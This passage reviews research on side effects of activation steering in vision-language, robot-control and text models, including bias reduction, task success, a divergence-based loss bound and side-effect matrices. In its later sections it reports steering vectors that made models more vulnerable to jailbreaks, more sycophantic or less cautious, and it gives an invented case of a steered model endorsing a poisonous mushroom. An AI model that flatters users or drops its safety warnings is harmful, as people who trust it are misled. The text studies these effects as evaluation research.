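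The capability loss from stronger steering differs greatly between models. Gemma-3-12B had no measurable loss at full strength. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a strength of 0.2 lowered bias by 10.4 points and unambiguous accuracy by 0.8 points. Raising the strength from 0.2 to 1 lowered bias by only 6.7 more points and accuracy by another 15.7. This trade-off curve bends sharply somewhere between the two strengths, while the one for abstention is nearly straight. The researchers also plotted bias against λ and found that it fell steadily with DSO, while the curves were irregular for CAA and ITI, an earlier method that steers attention heads. This makes λ easier to use with DSO, but it doesn't imply that the capability loss also grows steadily.

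DSO's advantage over ITI is clearest on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the two methods reached about the same bias. ITI lowered bias to 21.8 per cent and reduced the MMMU score by 10.8 points. DSO at moderate strength lowered bias to 22.9 per cent and reduced the MMMU score by 1.4 points. CAA and a prompt telling the model to be unbiased barely reduced bias on this task, and both increased it on Llama.

DSO doesn't always reduce bias the most. For Llama's hiring choices in a second image collection, GenderBias-VL, the prompt reduced bias from 14.8 to 8.4 per cent, while DSO reduced it only to 12.4. However, the prompt lowered unambiguous accuracy by 6.5 points and DSO by 0.7. CAA's results for the two Gemma models in this collection are nearly identical, even though the unsteered models differ, so one set may be a copying error.

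### Would a coin toss do as well?

An easy way to remove bias is to ignore the picture and choose at random. The model would then get half of the unambiguous pairs wrong, which makes random choice a useful baseline for judging DSO's losses.

Suppose a program replaces a share q of the unsteered model's choices with coin tosses. Bias shrinks to (1 − q) times its original value, and accuracy becomes

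(1 − q) × original accuracy + q × 50

The table applies this formula to occupation identification in GenderBias-VL. For each model, q is the share of coin tosses needed to match DSO's bias at full strength.

| Model | Bias | Accuracy with DSO | Accuracy with coin tosses | MMMU with DSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.2 → 17.6 | 94.8 → 91.8 | 72.4 | 41.3 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 → 14.0 | 97.0 → 94.9 | 73.5 | 46.0 → 45.5 |
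| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9 → 17.5 | 92.0 → 69.0 | 71.7 | 40.2 → 39.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 35.0 → 19.6 | 96.8 → 72.5 | 76.2 | 46.7 → 47.1 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 30.4 → 27.3 | 93.7 → 89.0 | 89.2 | 37.0 → 35.8 |

On the Qwen models, DSO is far better than coin tosses, so it must have specifically changed how they treat ambiguous pairs. On Llama and the two Gemma models, it is no better. Gemma-3-12B lost 24.3 points, about half of its advantage over guessing, yet its MMMU score rose slightly, so checking only MMMU would have missed the damage to the task the model was meant to do fairly. On SocialCounterfactuals, DSO beat the coin-toss estimate by 3 to 22 points on all five models, so the problem is not general.

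The most helpful answer for the blind user to an ambiguous pair would be "both". The supplement to *DSO* reports that the models gave that answer less than 1 per cent of the time, and less than 5 per cent even when the prompt invited it. DSO makes the choice between the two people fairer but does not make the answer more complete. The supplement also extends the method to race and shows that bias falls as λ rises, but it gives no capability scores for that experiment.

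A text-only experiment in the same paper shows another kind of loss. The model had to identify whom a pronoun referred to and could answer "don't know". At full steering strength, bias in Qwen2.5-3B fell from 60.4 to 5.9 per cent, and accuracy on unambiguous questions rose from 88.5 to 99.7 per cent. But "don't know" answers to those questions rose from 13.6 to 45.6 per cent. The accuracy figures must therefore cover only the questions the model answered, which means the share of all unambiguous questions it got right fell from about 76 to 54 per cent.

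Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, fell by only 2.2 points in that experiment. *Shifting Perspectives* (2026) reports that, in text-only models, steering vectors lowered MMLU scores less than three other ways of reducing bias. That is encouraging for general knowledge, but unnecessary "don't know" answers can increase a lot even when MMLU scores change little.

### How large a loss the theorem allows

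Call the unsteered model π and the steered one π_λ. The theorem says that the average score can't change by more than an amount that depends on how much the two models' answers differ:

|E[u under π] − E[u under π_λ]| ≤ σ √(2f(λ))

Here u is the score for an answer, such as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and E is the average over questions and answers. σ bounds how widely the score varies under the unsteered model. For any score between 0 and 1, σ is at most 0.5.

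The divergence f(λ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the unsteered model's answers to the steered model's. For one question it is

Σ π_λ(y) log(π_λ(y) / π(y))

summed over all possible answers y, with natural logarithms, and f(λ) is its average over the questions. It is zero if steering never changes the probability of any answer.

The proof starts from a standard inequality, which says that for any positive number η the rise in the average score is at most

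f(λ)/η + σ²η/2

The first term is large for small η and the second for large η. Their sum is smallest at η = √(2f(λ))/σ, where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2f(λ)). Applying the same argument to −u gives the limit on a fall.

If the score is between 0 and 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the largest possible loss is 0.5 × √0.04 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. The next table gives the limit for other divergences.

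| Divergence | Largest possible loss (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 |

The bound grows with the square root of the divergence, so a guarantee ten times as strict needs a divergence a hundred times smaller. At a divergence of 2 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the bound is at least 100 points and no such score can fall by more than that.

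Steering can cause a loss about as large as the theorem allows. Suppose the unsteered model has a 50 per cent chance of answering a two-option question correctly, and the steered model has a 40 per cent chance. The divergence is 0.4 × log(0.8) + 0.6 × log(1.2), or about 0.02. The loss is 10 percentage points, which is about the most the theorem allows at that divergence.

The guarantee is weaker for longer answers, because the divergence of an answer is the sum of the divergences at each token. An average divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens, which allows a loss of up to 22 points.

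### Which tasks does the bound cover?

The theorem limits the loss on a test only if f(λ) is the divergence on that test's questions. The theorem is stated for questions from a capability benchmark such as MMMU, but its proof uses questions from the dataset used to reduce bias, for both the divergence and the score. Paes and colleagues measured the divergence only when the models identified occupations in SocialCounterfactuals, so their measurements don't bound the loss in MMMU, reading or counting.

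In an extreme case, steering could leave every answer about doctors unchanged but turn every answer about receipts into nonsense. The divergence on the doctor pictures would be zero, even though the model could no longer read receipts. NullSteer's null-space guarantee has a similar limit, since it covers only the sampled harmless activations and their combinations. DSO probably changes answers more on the pictures it was trained on than on MMMU, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

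Paes and colleagues didn't enforce the limit δ during training either, because bias kept falling even at divergences as high as 64. They use λ to control the divergence after training instead. At a divergence of 64, the formula allows a loss of up to 566 points. They found that the divergence rises with λ, so a small enough λ would make the bound useful, but again they checked this only on the occupation task.

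Without divergences for the capability tests, nobody can say how far the measured losses lie below the bound. But the theorem also implies that, for scores between 0 and 1, the divergence is at least 2 × loss². Qwen2.5-VL-7B's loss of 8.3 points on MMMU implies a divergence of at least 0.014 on those questions, and Gemma-3-12B's loss of 24.3 points implies at least 0.12 on the unambiguous pairs. The true divergences could be much larger.

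Even a divergence measured on the right test limits only the average loss. Suppose the divergence over a whole benchmark is 0.02, so the total score can fall by at most 10 points. If a tenth of the questions involve reading and all the change is in those questions, their divergence is 0.2, and reading accuracy could fall by up to 32 points.

The theorem could still be useful in deployment, because measuring divergence doesn't require correct answers. An engineer could sample the steered model's answers to real user requests, compare their probabilities under both models, and estimate the divergence for each kind of request. A small divergence would limit the loss for any score between 0 and 1, including scores for which no benchmark exists. The limit would apply only to requests like the sampled ones. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 point would also require a divergence of no more than 0.0002,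 which may make the steering too weak to reduce bias.

### A method that preserves the length of each activation

In *GGSS*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee about the activations instead of the answers. They run the VLM on photographs that differ only in a person's perceived race or gender and find the directions along which the activations change. GGSS then rotates each image token away from those directions. A gate increases the rotation for tokens with a large component along those directions, such as tokens for faces or clothing.

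The rotation keeps each vector's length the same. This avoids one source of damage, since subtracting a direction changes a vector's length as well as where it points. But it doesn't limit the loss in any ability, because a vector of the same length can still point somewhere that makes the model describe the wrong thing.

Sun and colleagues compared GGSS with ten other methods on four VLMs. GGSS had the lowest average bias on all four, with a statistically significant reduction on three, and MMStar scores stayed within 0.6 points of the unsteered model's, a difference of nine questions out of 1,500. It preserved general performance better than DSO did at full strength, though the models and bias tests differ. DSO's results on Gemma are still a reason to be cautious about relying on a steady general benchmark score. GGSS steers the tokens for faces and clothing most, so it would make sense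 to look for a loss on questions about a person's uniform, age or expression.

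## Steering robots, navigation and driving models: loss measured as failed tasks

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a VLM trained further to control a robot. It takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the mug in the microwave", and outputs a small arm movement instead of text. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model runs again. One attempt at a task can take hundreds of these steps.

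An error at one step changes the model's input at the next. If a steered arm grips a mug off-centre, the next picture shows a tilted mug, which the training data may not have covered. A small increase in the error rate can therefore cause many more tasks to fail. Suppose each step carries a 0.05 per cent chance of a mistake that the robot can't recover from. Over 900 steps, 64 per cent of runs succeed. If steering doubles that chance to 0.1 per cent, only 41 per cent succeed. A test that scored steps individually would need tens of thousands of steps to detect the difference.

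Researchers measure task success, the share of runs in which the robot completes its task. When steering targets something else, such as how high the arm moves, a fall in task success is the collateral loss. This measure misses some harm, because a robot told to close a microwave succeeds even if it knocks over a glass first.

### Fixed strength and adjustable strength

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered the height and speed of a simulated robot arm. Part of each layer in the language model adds up fixed vectors v, one per neuron, with weights m that depend on the input:

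output = Σ mᵢvᵢ

The ten steered neurons have vectors that favour words such as "up", "left" and "forward". Fixed steering replaces their weights with a single number (5, 10 or 20) at every step. A strength of 0 would therefore switch the neurons off, whereas in most methods it leaves the model unchanged.

Their alternative adjusts the strength during the run. At each step t, a controller measures the error e, which is the target height or speed minus the current one, and sets

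αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5 Σe + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

The first term responds to the current error, the second to the accumulated error and the third to how fast the error is changing. This is a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. Babu and colleagues limit its output to between 0 and 20. They also used reinforcement learning (RL) to train a second controller separately for each task, with one reward for height or speed and another for completing the task.

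They tested all of these on OpenVLA, a VLA model with 7 billion parameters, using four sets of tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table gives averages over the four sets, calculated from the paper's results.

| Steering | Height (cm) | Success when steering height (%) | Speed (cm/s) | Success when steering speed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 71.4 | 14.2 | 71.4 |
| Fixed, 5 | 79.1 | 70.8 | 14.4 | 71.6 |
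| Fixed, 10 | 79.0 | 71.3 | 14.1 | 57.9 |
| Fixed, 20 | 75.6 | 27.4 | 12.3 | 1.9 |
| PID controller | 79.1 | 71.0 | 14.3 | 72.5 |
| RL controller | 78.7 | 73.9 | 14.2 | 76.1 |

The robot failed nearly every task when steered for speed at a fixed strength of 20. It moved more slowly on average but faster in the fast phases, which suggests jerky movement. Steering for height at the same strength lowered the arm's average height in all four sets of tasks.

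Babu and colleagues conclude that the controllers give a better trade-off between steering and task success. On LIBERO, the controllers preserved task success, but they should cause almost no loss there because they barely changed behaviour. The average speed stayed at about 14 cm/s when the target was 30 cm/s, and the average height didn't rise at all when the target was twice the starting height.

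The PID formula may explain why the speed didn't change. The arm was about 16 cm/s too slow, which is an error of 0.16 if the controller works in metres per second. The proportional term is then about 0.6, and the integral term adds 0.08 per step. After 20 steps, the control horizon given in the paper, the strength would be about 2, well below the weakest fixed setting. If the controller worked in centimetres per second, the strength would jump to its limit of 20 at once, and the robot would probably have failed as often as it did at a fixed strength of 20.

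Evidence for the controllers is stronger on a second benchmark, BridgeData V2. Its height measure sums the arm's distance above a threshold over the whole run.

| Steering | Height measure | Success (%) | Speed | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 40.0 | 16.9 | 40.0 |
| Fixed, 20 | 48.0 | 12.5 | 25.2 | 14.9 |
| PID controller | 47.3 | 46.0 | 18.9 | 45.8 |
| RL controller | 48.1 | 47.6 | 21.4 | 48.9 |

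The height measure is hard to interpret because it grows with the length of the run. On X-VLA, another model, steering at a fixed strength of 20 raised the measure from 162 to 627, while the arm's average height fell from 1.04 to 1.02 metres and success fell from 59 to 25 per cent. Failed runs that continued until the time limit probably account for much of the increase. Average speed doesn't have this problem, and the RL controller raised it by 26 per cent while success also rose. This is the paper's best evidence that a robot can be steered without failing more tasks.

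It is less clear that adjusting the strength during the run produced this result. The only fixed strength reported on BridgeData is 20, and a weaker one might have done as well. A good comparison would test the controller against a fixed strength equal to its average. The RL controller was also trained to complete the tasks, which could raise success without any steering of speed. On LIBERO, the controller raised success by 2.5 and 4.8 points while height and speed stayed about the same.

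One of the paper's examples shows why adjusting the steering strength during a task could help. The robot has to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. At a fixed strength, the arm rises too far and hits the top of the microwave. The RL controller reduces the strength as the mug goes in, and the robot finishes the task. The main results don't include collision counts, so they can't show whether the controllers reduced collisions overall.

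### Tasks the robot already did well

Steering can also aim to raise task success itself. The loss to look for is then in runs that would have succeeded without it.

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, record a robot's activations in successful and failed runs of a task. For each kind of run, they build a filter that keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. If the variance along a direction is s, the filter keeps the share

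s / (s + 1/a²)

where a is a setting. With a = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90 per cent of its size, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20 per cent. They combine the two filters into a matrix C, which keeps directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures. The steered activation is

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

C can only shrink an activation, so at β = 0.1 the change is at most 10 per cent of the activation's length. A strength of 0.1 or 0.3 was the best choice in over 90 per cent of cases.

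On ten long LIBERO tasks, the success rate of a VLA model called π0.5 rose from 43 to 80 per cent with the version that uses a separate filter for each step in generating an action. But Miao and colleagues needed failures to build the filter, and fully trained models rarely fail on LIBERO or on MetaWorld, another benchmark, so they used early training checkpoints for both. This left few tasks on which steering could do visible harm.

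Unsteered π0.5 succeeded in 93 per cent of runs on each of three MetaWorld tasks. When steered with one filter for all steps, it succeeded in 100, 93 and 93 per cent. The paper reports 30 test runs per task, but these scores, like most of those for π0.5, are multiples of 1/15, which would fit 15 runs. In that case, 42 of 45 runs succeeded without steering and 43 with it. A large average loss is therefore unlikely, but a loss of several points could have gone unnoticed.

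The second filter is built from failures, so it can't be built for a task the model never fails. Miao and colleagues then use only the filter for successes, which they describe as safe and test on high-scoring tasks in an appendix. In the main results, it kept success on one such LIBERO task at 100 per cent. On a kitchen task with a stand mixer, it lowered π0.5's success from 67 to 53 per cent, although that is only two more failures in 15 runs.

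Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tested a fully trained π0.5 in changed scenes, for example with objects moved or the background replaced. They trained linear classifiers to tell the activations of successful runs from those of failed ones, and used the classifiers' weights as steering vectors. Steering raised average success on 15 simulated tasks from 44.4 to 66.2 per cent, while steering along a random direction gave 44.0 per cent.

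They chose tasks on which the unsteered model succeeded in roughly 10 to 85 per cent of runs and excluded settings where it scored nearly 100 per cent. This suits measuring gains, but it excludes the tasks where success could have fallen furthest. Success on the highest-scoring task they kept, putting ketchup in a basket, stayed at 84.7 per cent. Success on two others fell by 3.3 and 4.0 points, which could be chance. They could have measured the loss by leaving the steering on while the robot worked in the original scenes.

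The results also depend on tuning for each task. Lei and colleagues chose the strength from five values and, where the first direction lowered success, tried the opposite one. In six of the 15 tasks, they steered towards what the classifier associates with failure, even though we might expect steering away from it to work better. Success on one of these tasks, putting milk in a basket, still rose from 19.3 to 72.7 per cent. An engineer therefore can't tell from the classifier alone whether a steering vector will help or harm.

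Using a steering vector in the wrong setting can clearly reduce task success. Lei and colleagues took a vector fitted to putting alphabet soup in a basket in a scene where the objects had been moved, and applied it to the same instruction with a different background. Success fell to 46 per cent, compared with an unsteered average of 59.3 per cent. They suggest that the robot was confusing the soup with butter in the first scene and with salad dressing in the second, so the vector corrected the wrong mistake.

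Miao and colleagues also tried their filters on other tasks. Many of these transfers raised success rates, but for two kitchen tasks the rate fell by 20 points even in the second-best result listed. These figures need checking, because some conflict with the main results. One transfer reportedly gained 80 points on a task where the unsteered model already succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The transfer experiment may have used different baselines.

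### A navigation robot that gets a second chance

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) steered models that guide a robot through a building by following written directions. One of them, AwareVLN, can choose its next movement directly or write out its reasoning first. It wrote out its reasoning in 12 per cent of decisions with the camera it was trained on, but in 3 per cent with a fisheye camera mounted lower, like the one on the real robot.

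To make the model reason more often, Makowski and colleagues took the average difference between its activations when reasoning and when acting directly, and added this vector at one layer on the first output token. The table gives the share of 306 decisions in which the model reasoned.

| Strength | Averaged vector (%) | Random vector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 55 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 90 | 2.6 |
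| 4 | 100 | 1.6 |

The random vector had no such effect, so the averaged vector controls whether the model reasons. But these figures don't measure whether the robot reaches its destination, and the paper doesn't report the success rate at each strength. At a strength of 4, the model reasons before every decision, about eight times as often as it did with its original camera. This could slow the robot down or change decisions that were already right.

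In over 40 real-world trials, steering raised the success rate from 37.2 to 74.4 per cent. Each trial began with the unsteered model. If an operator saw it take a wrong turn without correcting itself, or get stuck in a loop, the researchers switched on steering at a strength of 3. The percentages are consistent with 43 trials, with 16 successes before steering and 16 more among the 27 failures.

This design could not show whether steering harms successful runs, because none of them were steered. The 16 successes counted towards both totals, so the second total could not be lower than the first. Steering from the start might have caused some of those runs to fail.

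A second chance could also explain part of the gain. If the robot had tried again without steering and succeeded at its original rate of 37.2 per cent, it would have completed about 10 of the 27 failed trials, raising total success to about 60 per cent. The real figure might be lower, since the failed trials were probably harder than average and the robot continued from a bad position. To find out, the researchers could have continued half of the failed trials without steering, or with a random vector. For another comparison, they could have forced the first word of the model's reasoning, which might produce the same behaviour without changing any activations.

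Makowski and colleagues steered a second model, DualVLN, by fixing the values of neurons linked to direction words. Favouring "forward" over "turn" increased forward movements by 3.2 per cent and reduced left turns by 19.3 per cent, but right turns by only 0.8 per cent. A robot that makes fewer left turns could easily miss its route. The experiment covered only five episodes, and the paper reports no success rate for it.

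### Driving models that describe the road

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) steered five small VLMs, one of them in two versions. The models only described still pictures from a driving simulator and didn't control a car. The steering vectors came from classifiers trained to detect, for example, whether a pedestrian is in the road. Adding or subtracting the pedestrian vector should make the model report a pedestrian who isn't there or leave out one who is.

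In one example from Theodoridis and colleagues, steering Ovis2.5 towards "no person" removed the pedestrian from its description, as intended. The steered description also called a stop sign a yield sign, an error that matters for driving, and left out the utility poles and streetlights. Theodoridis and colleagues write that "we do not appear to break their behaviour" and that the rest of each description remains accurate, but this example suggests otherwise.

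The appendix reports success rates on 50 pictures for each model and concept. For removing a pedestrian, they range from 94 to 100 per cent. Theodoridis and colleagues tried five steering strengths on each picture and counted a success if at least one of the resulting descriptions changed the target and kept the rest accurate. A picture could count as a success even if the other four descriptions were nonsense. An engineer has to choose a strength in advance, but the appendix gives no success rate for any single strength.

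The rule also combines the target effect and the collateral loss in one number. If the pedestrian disappears but the rest of the description becomes wrong, the picture doesn't count as a success. It doesn't count as a failure either, because the paper defines a failure as a picture where no description mentions the target change. The appendix doesn't report how the researchers judged accuracy or how often the unsteered descriptions were accurate, so we can't calculate how much accuracy the models lost.

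DriveFusionQA, the only model in the group trained specifically for driving, shows the clearest sign of damage. Theodoridis and colleagues tried to make it report two pedestrians instead of one. Steering succeeded in three of the 38 pictures where the unsteered description mentioned one pedestrian. They observed that the steered model fell back on generic sentences such as "The car is driving forward slowly", which may be true but leave out the pedestrian. The unsteered model sometimes gave answers like this too, but not for these 38 pictures. The appendix doesn't report how many of the 35 unsuccessful cases ended this way, although that count would directly measure the loss of informativeness.

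## Changes in behaviour that nobody meant to steer

Suppose a company steers a vision-language model towards a cheerful tone. A user sends a photograph of a mushroom and writes, "I picked this one because it's safe to eat." Before steering, the model warned that it was a death cap. After steering, it congratulates the user on the find. On a benchmark that asks which of four mushrooms is in the picture, both versions choose the death cap and get the same score. The steered model can still recognise the mushroom, but it has become more likely to agree with a dangerous mistake.

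A capability benchmark would miss this change because its questions contain no flattery, pressure or misleading content, and a missing warning doesn't affect the score. A steered model can therefore become more flattering, more biased or less cautious without losing accuracy. Most research on such changes used text-only models.

### Level test scores, changed behaviour

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three text-only models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered the models to stop refusing harmful requests, to hallucinate less or to show less bias. They then measured the side effects on a collection of 18 datasets that also covers reasoning, moral judgement, political views and social behaviours such as flattery. Their summary measure, entanglement, is

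entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average covers all datasets outside the target. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. If four scores change by +10, −10, +10 and −10 points, their plain average change is 0 but their entanglement is 10. A single fall of 20 points among four scores also gives 10, so the total doesn't show which behaviour changed.

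Testing only reasoning would have revealed almost no side effects, because entanglement for reasoning stayed below 2 per cent in every case. For social behaviours and for moral and political judgement, entanglement exceeded 10 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 per cent on the other two models. In the worst case, a social behaviour deteriorated by 76 per cent.

The way Siu and colleagues selected settings may partly explain the stable reasoning scores. They discarded any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a divergence of more than 0.1. A score can still change by up to 22 points within this limit, according to the same kind of inequality as in DSO's theorem. Without the limit, entanglement often more than doubled for refusal and hallucination steering. The averages also include methods that barely changed the behaviour they targeted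 and so were unlikely to do damage.

The direction of a side effect can differ between models. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25 per cent to the right in one model and 28 per cent to the left in another. Gating reduced entanglement for refusal steering. For bias steering, the gate opened too often because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it.

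Other studies found that steering for a harmless purpose can make a language model less safe. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors meant to improve reasoning or produce well-structured output made models much more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six text-only models towards traits such as openness and agreement with the user. Some vectors made the models give more unsafe answers and others fewer, and the effect was hard to predict from the trait's name.

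### Reading a matrix of side effects

A matrix shows each side effect separately, with one row for each behaviour that researchers steer and one column for each behaviour they measure. The numbers in this example are invented. Each is the change in a judge's score, on a scale from 1 to 4, when researchers steer a VLM towards the behaviour in that row.

| Steered towards | Cheerfulness | Flattery | Caution |
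|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerfulness | +1.2 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Flattery | +0.1 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| Caution | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

The diagonal entries, from +1.2 at the top left to +0.9 at the bottom right, are the intended effects, and all the others are side effects. The top row describes the company's cheerful model, which flatters users more and warns them less. In the last column, steering towards either of the other behaviours lowers caution, so the engineer should check caution whenever steering this model.

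The matrix isn't symmetric, so measuring how steering towards one trait affects another doesn't show the reverse effect. Steering towards cheerfulness raises flattery by 0.5, but steering towards flattery raises cheerfulness by only 0.1. Even the signs can differ. Steering towards flattery lowers caution by 0.3, while steering towards caution raises flattery by 0.2, perhaps because a hesitant model defers more to the user.

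*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) provides the numbers for a small real matrix. It covers two kinds of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a text-only Llama model, one about facts and the other about opinions. The entries show how many percentage points each sycophancy rate moved across the steering strengths tested.

| Vector | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
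|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 11 | 59 |

The factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost as much as it changed factual sycophancy, while the opinion vector was much more specific. In a Gemma model, however, each vector worked about as well on the other kind of sycophancy as on its own. We therefore can't assume that cross-effects measured on one model will hold for another.

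A side effect can be nearly as strong as deliberate steering. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered two text-only models with ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge. Nobody had built these vectors to reduce sycophancy, but the selected ones achieved 68 to 98 per cent of the reduction from a purpose-built vector. The effect was welcome, and one of the models, Qwen, still judged all 16 factual claims correctly in a separate test. With so few claims, however, its true error rate could be as high as 17 per cent.

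### Side effects among 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues built a much larger matrix for each of three text-only models. Each matrix has a column for each of 67 behaviours but only 47 to 52 rows, because they left out the rows for behaviours that their vectors couldn't reliably change.

For each row, they found the range of steering strengths that didn't make the text degenerate. They chose five strengths in this range and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at every strength. A judge model then scored each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. The prompts included vague requests, broken code, angry complaints and questions that sound harmful, because the test can only detect a change in a behaviour if the prompts give it a chance to appear.

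They fitted a line to the scores for each prompt, averaged the slopes and multiplied by the width of the range:

effect = width × average slope

If flattery rises by 0.1 for each unit of strength and the range is 5 units wide, the effect is 0.5.

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so disturbing the model can't by itself explain the results. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, compared with 9 for steering towards detecting harmful intent.

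Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly changed the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Many of these side effects come from one shared pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, which accounts for about 64 per cent of the variation in the matrix. Answer length accounts for at most 19 per cent of the measured effects, so counting words wouldn't be enough to detect the pattern. About half of the significant effects stayed much the same after Ong and colleagues removed it.

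The judge's scores need more checking against human ratings. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but Ong and colleagues report that blind human ratings matched its ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours. Two language models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that a person would notice the same changes.

### Can side effects be predicted?

Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 answers per model to build the matrix. They therefore tried to forecast it from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers. For each behaviour j, they trained a probe rⱼ, a direction that detects the behaviour in the activations of a later layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the steered layer. The forecast for the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is

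forecast(i → j) = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

where vᵢ is the steering vector for i. Consider an invented example with two dimensions. Let the steering vectors be v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the probes r_A = (1, −0.4) and r_B = (0, 1). Suppose W turns (x, y) into (x, 0.5x + y).

Steering towards A produces (1, 0.5) at the later layer, so the forecast effect on B is +0.5. Steering towards B produces (0, 1), so the forecast effect on A is −0.4. The two steering vectors are at right angles, so a forecast based on their similarity would be zero in both cases.

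For the tenth of side effects that it forecast to be largest, the method predicted the sign correctly 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. The rank correlation between the forecasts and the measurements was only 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measured data, so Ong and colleagues' description of side effects as "largely predictable" seems too strong. An engineer could use the forecasts to decide what to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

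Researchers also disagree about whether a simpler check, comparing a steering vector with the model's refusal direction, can predict effects on safety. Li and colleagues found that in five of six models, vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model more vulnerable to a jailbreak, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. Ong and colleagues, however, found no positive correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusal.

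Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the disagreement. But Li and colleagues used only about nine vectors per model, judging by their p-values, and these correlations come from the attack with the clearest effect. Ong and colleagues used about 50 vectors, and most of their prompts were harmless. Until someone repeats both tests with the same vectors and prompts, a low similarity to the refusal direction is weak evidence that a vector won't affect safety.

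Further training may also create side effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model in which steering towards one behaviour also produced a second. In Qwen3.5-9B without that fine-tuning, the second behaviour did not appear at any layer or strength tested, although each setting had only ten questions. Developers usually make a VLM by training a language model further on images, so a matrix measured on the original text model may not hold for the VLM.

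Steering two behaviours at once needs its own test, because the combined side effects may differ from the sum of the side effects of steering each one alone. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), a text-only study of 53 traits, steers pairs of traits together and classifies the joint result.

### Does a prompt cause fewer side effects?

The comparison of 23 methods mentioned earlier comes from SteerScope, a text-only evaluation suite. In that comparison, no activation steering method beat a well-written prompt without larger side effects. Yang and colleagues, who created the suite, ran it on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its 15 metrics cover the target effect, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, how well each method generalises, and how much training data it needs.

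The side effects were combined by putting 11 of the losses on a common scale and averaging them. A-PSR, a learned and gated method, raised the larger model's target score by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average loss of 0.12.

Unlike entanglement, this average lets gains and losses cancel out. If steering improves truthfulness by 0.2 and worsens bias by 0.2, the two changes add up to zero. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied between individual metrics, so an engineer concerned about bias needs the bias score itself.

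Side effects also tended to grow when the prompts changed from English to another language. The table shows the smaller model's results for English prompts and its average results across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. All scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Target gain, English | Target gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
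| Well-written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Averaged-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The averaged-difference vector had the same target effect in every setting, but it made the model's answers much less relevant to the question in languages other than English. Testing only in English would have missed more than half of the loss in relevance.

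### What researchers have measured in multimodal models

In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) steered two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Idefics2-8B, through the input image instead of changing their activations directly. They computed ordinary steering vectors, then adjusted an image's pixels until it produced similar activations. Showing the model this image had much the same effect as adding the vector. The targets were refusal, sycophancy and compliance with requests such as shutting the system down.

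To look for side effects, they ran the steered models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, or about 14 questions, and rose by at most 0.3. This is good evidence that the images did little harm to the models' ability to answer exam questions. But MMLU questions are text-only, so the test could not detect a loss in describing or reading pictures. They also ran it only with the steering images, so it doesn't measure the effects of the original vectors.

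Phute and Balakrishnan report how each steering image affected the behaviour it targeted, but not how it affected the other two behaviours they studied. For example, the image that reduces refusal might also increase sycophancy. They already had vectors, images and test questions for all three behaviours, so they could have run every intervention on every test and filled a three-by-three matrix for each VLM.

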